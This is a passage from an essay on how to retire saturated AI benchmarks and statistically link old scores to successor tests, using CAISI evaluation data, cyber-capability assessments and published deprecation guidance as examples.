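In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST (CAISI, 2026) ran four models on both SWE-bench Verified and PortBench. PortBench is CAISI's own secret test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. Nobody has proposed PortBench as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, but the scores can stand in for an overlap period in a trial link between the two benchmarks.

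The last two columns of the table show how much harder PortBench is on Rasch's scale. The first of them assumes a perfect model would score 100 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The second assumes 83.6 per cent, the limit implied by OpenAI's audit if no model can pass the faulty tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Link, 100% attainable | Link, 83.6% attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
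| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 1.36 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 1.29 | 2.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 0.92 | 2.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 0.18 | 2.17 |

The link is useless without the correction for faulty tasks because it varies too much from model to model. With the correction, the four models agree to within 0.27 units, and PortBench comes out about 2.3 units harder.

Some of this agreement must be luck. If GPT-5.5 had scored one point higher on SWE-bench Verified, its corrected link would have been 0.5 units larger. A gentler slope on the older test could also explain much of the pattern. The limit of 83.6 per cent is also uncertain, and a limit of 85 per cent would reduce the average link to 2.1. That change is about as large as the whole spread between the four models, so auditing the old tasks would probably improve this link more than testing extra models.

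The link would also hold only for CAISI's settings. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because its instructions, software and limits on text differ from theirs.

Once testers have published a link between the old and new scales, the old scores can stay as they are, as the recommended frequencies do under Lodewyck and Ido's rule. Anyone who converts an old score to the new scale has to add the link's error to the score's uncertainty.

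The retirement date matters most to people who have written the old test into a contract, a safety policy or a law. CCTF (2025) asks institutes to tell users of time signals about the timetable early enough for them to change any regulations.

Old benchmarks remain useful after retirement, as caesium fountains will after the second is redefined. The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview first completed in April 2026, was still useful in July for testing Kimi K3, a Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model, reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

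Testers can also use a saturated test to find mistakes in their set-up. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions on which leading models score around 90 per cent or more, and reproduced the developer's result before trusting the rest of its own measurements. Such a test can catch regressions too, even though it has little room to show improvement. If a model's score on 500 tasks drops from 98 to 95 per cent after an update, the fall is about 2.6 times its standard error.

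### What published guidance covers

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025), presented at a workshop on AI governance, contains the fullest existing proposal. It gives seven reasons for retiring a benchmark: saturation, leaked answers, unbalanced data, wrong labels, tasks that no longer matter, outdated assumptions and changes in what words mean. Under its framework, whoever retires the benchmark assesses it, writes a report and notifies its users. The report names an alternative, sets a timetable and explains how to read old results. If someone other than the benchmark's makers issues the report, the makers can appeal.

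San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no numerical thresholds, and compare their criteria to case law, which builds up from precedents. That approach is sensible for faults such as outdated assumptions, which nobody can measure on a common scale, but saturation is measurable. Without a number set in advance, a benchmark's makers can always find a reason to delay retiring it.

Two sample reports, which describe real faults but follow an invented process, show how the framework would treat old scores. Under the report on the original SWE-bench, past results are invalid for comparison and users should switch to SWE-bench Verified. Under the report on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, users should recalculate past results without the faulty tasks. Recalculation is the better approach, and it would also work for the original because SWE-bench Verified is a subset of it.

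Neither report covers a successor made of new tasks, and the framework doesn't require anyone to measure a link. San Joaquin and colleagues do point out that testers can immediately run a replacement on the models that took the old benchmark. They give this as a reason retirement is easy, but it also makes an overlap period possible.

Official guidance concentrates on running a single evaluation well. In January 2026 CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides them into choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, built on the draft in *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* advises testers to check whether a benchmark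 is saturated, whether its difficulty suits the purpose and whether answers may have leaked. It also advises them to always score answers in the same way, but allows them to adapt the prompt to each model when measuring its best performance.

That last piece of advice is right for measuring the most a model can do, but it causes a problem when linking an old test to a new one. If testers improve the prompts between the two tests, the link will include the effect of that improvement. Testers therefore need to keep settings fixed during an overlap period, even if they also report a higher score with better prompts.

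The network's guidance leaves out how to build benchmarks and interpret results, so it covers when to avoid a saturated test but not what to do with its old scores. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agree evaluations should be repeatable and state their uncertainty, both of which a published link would need.

### Benchmarks that last only months

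A retirement procedure modelled on the second can run much faster for benchmarks. It would need to, since metrologists have prepared the new second for more than a decade and ARC-AGI-3 saturated within six months. Most of the metrologists' time goes into building clocks, keeping them running and tracking down errors, whereas frozen models can take both the old and new tests in a few days. Writing the new test and auditing the old tasks take longer, but both can start before the trigger for retirement is met.

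The objection does hold when models go from failing every attempt to passing every one in a single generation, as they did on Zero Energy, because testers then have no intermediate scores to link. Partial credit reduces this problem. ExploitBench, for example, records how far a model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 completed none of the benchmark's 41 tasks to the most serious level, yet it scored 32 per cent overall, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2.

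Testers can also measure each model on several benchmarks, so that losing one doesn't break the scale. CAISI's general scale combines 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Kimi K3's place on the corresponding cybersecurity scale has an unusually wide margin of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

### Who would decide, and who would choose the tests?

No organisation has the authority over AI benchmarks that the CGPM has over SI units. NIST's practices and the network's guidance are both voluntary. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the European Union's AI Office could keep an official list of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Developers who sell models in the EU would then have to update their published documentation within a set time.

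Such a list would help with the retirement date, but a link needs no legal authority. Any competent group can measure one, and others can check it if the models and tasks are available. Electrical laboratories adopted the 1990 volt on a recommendation alone, but their customers wanted the same volt everywhere. An AI developer, by contrast, may prefer a benchmark that nobody else uses.

The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the choice of tests can matter. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, the model was roughly level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard against picking favourable ones. But CAISI is an American government body that was comparing a Chinese model with American ones, and outsiders can't rerun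 PortBench. The gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek chose its tests unfairly, since a model can be better at some things than others.

San Joaquin and colleagues add that developers resist retiring a benchmark because it breaks the continuity of rankings and undermines their past claims. A published link between the old and new scales would weaken that motive, because old results could still be interpreted on the new scale. The link wouldn't stop developers from training on the successor, so the models tested on both benchmarks should include some that were finished before the new tasks existed.

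### Withdrawn models

Testers can best prepare for the withdrawal of old models by holding the overlap period while those models are still available and keeping every answer the models give. If testers later find faulty tasks, they can rescore the saved answers without running the models again, as the College Board did with its answer sheets.

Models with public weights are a second safeguard. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented computers under its own control, and anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can repeat the test in ten years. CAISI estimates that the best Chinese models are about eight months behind the American ones. This lag helps in linking the old benchmark to its successor, unless the models score near zero on the successor.

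### Users who need only a ranking

Many people don't need such a procedure. A company buying the best programming model this month can look at a current benchmark that resembles its own work. The company doesn't need to know how scores on that benchmark relate to those from 2024, just as most watch owners don't need a more accurate second.

Continuity matters to people who compare models across time. CAISI couldn't have judged DeepSeek to be eight months behind without a scale that covered those months. A developer whose safety policy refers to a score on a retired test needs to know which score on the new test requires the same precautions. Only a few benchmarks serve these purposes, and testers could reasonably retire the rest without linking them to new ones.
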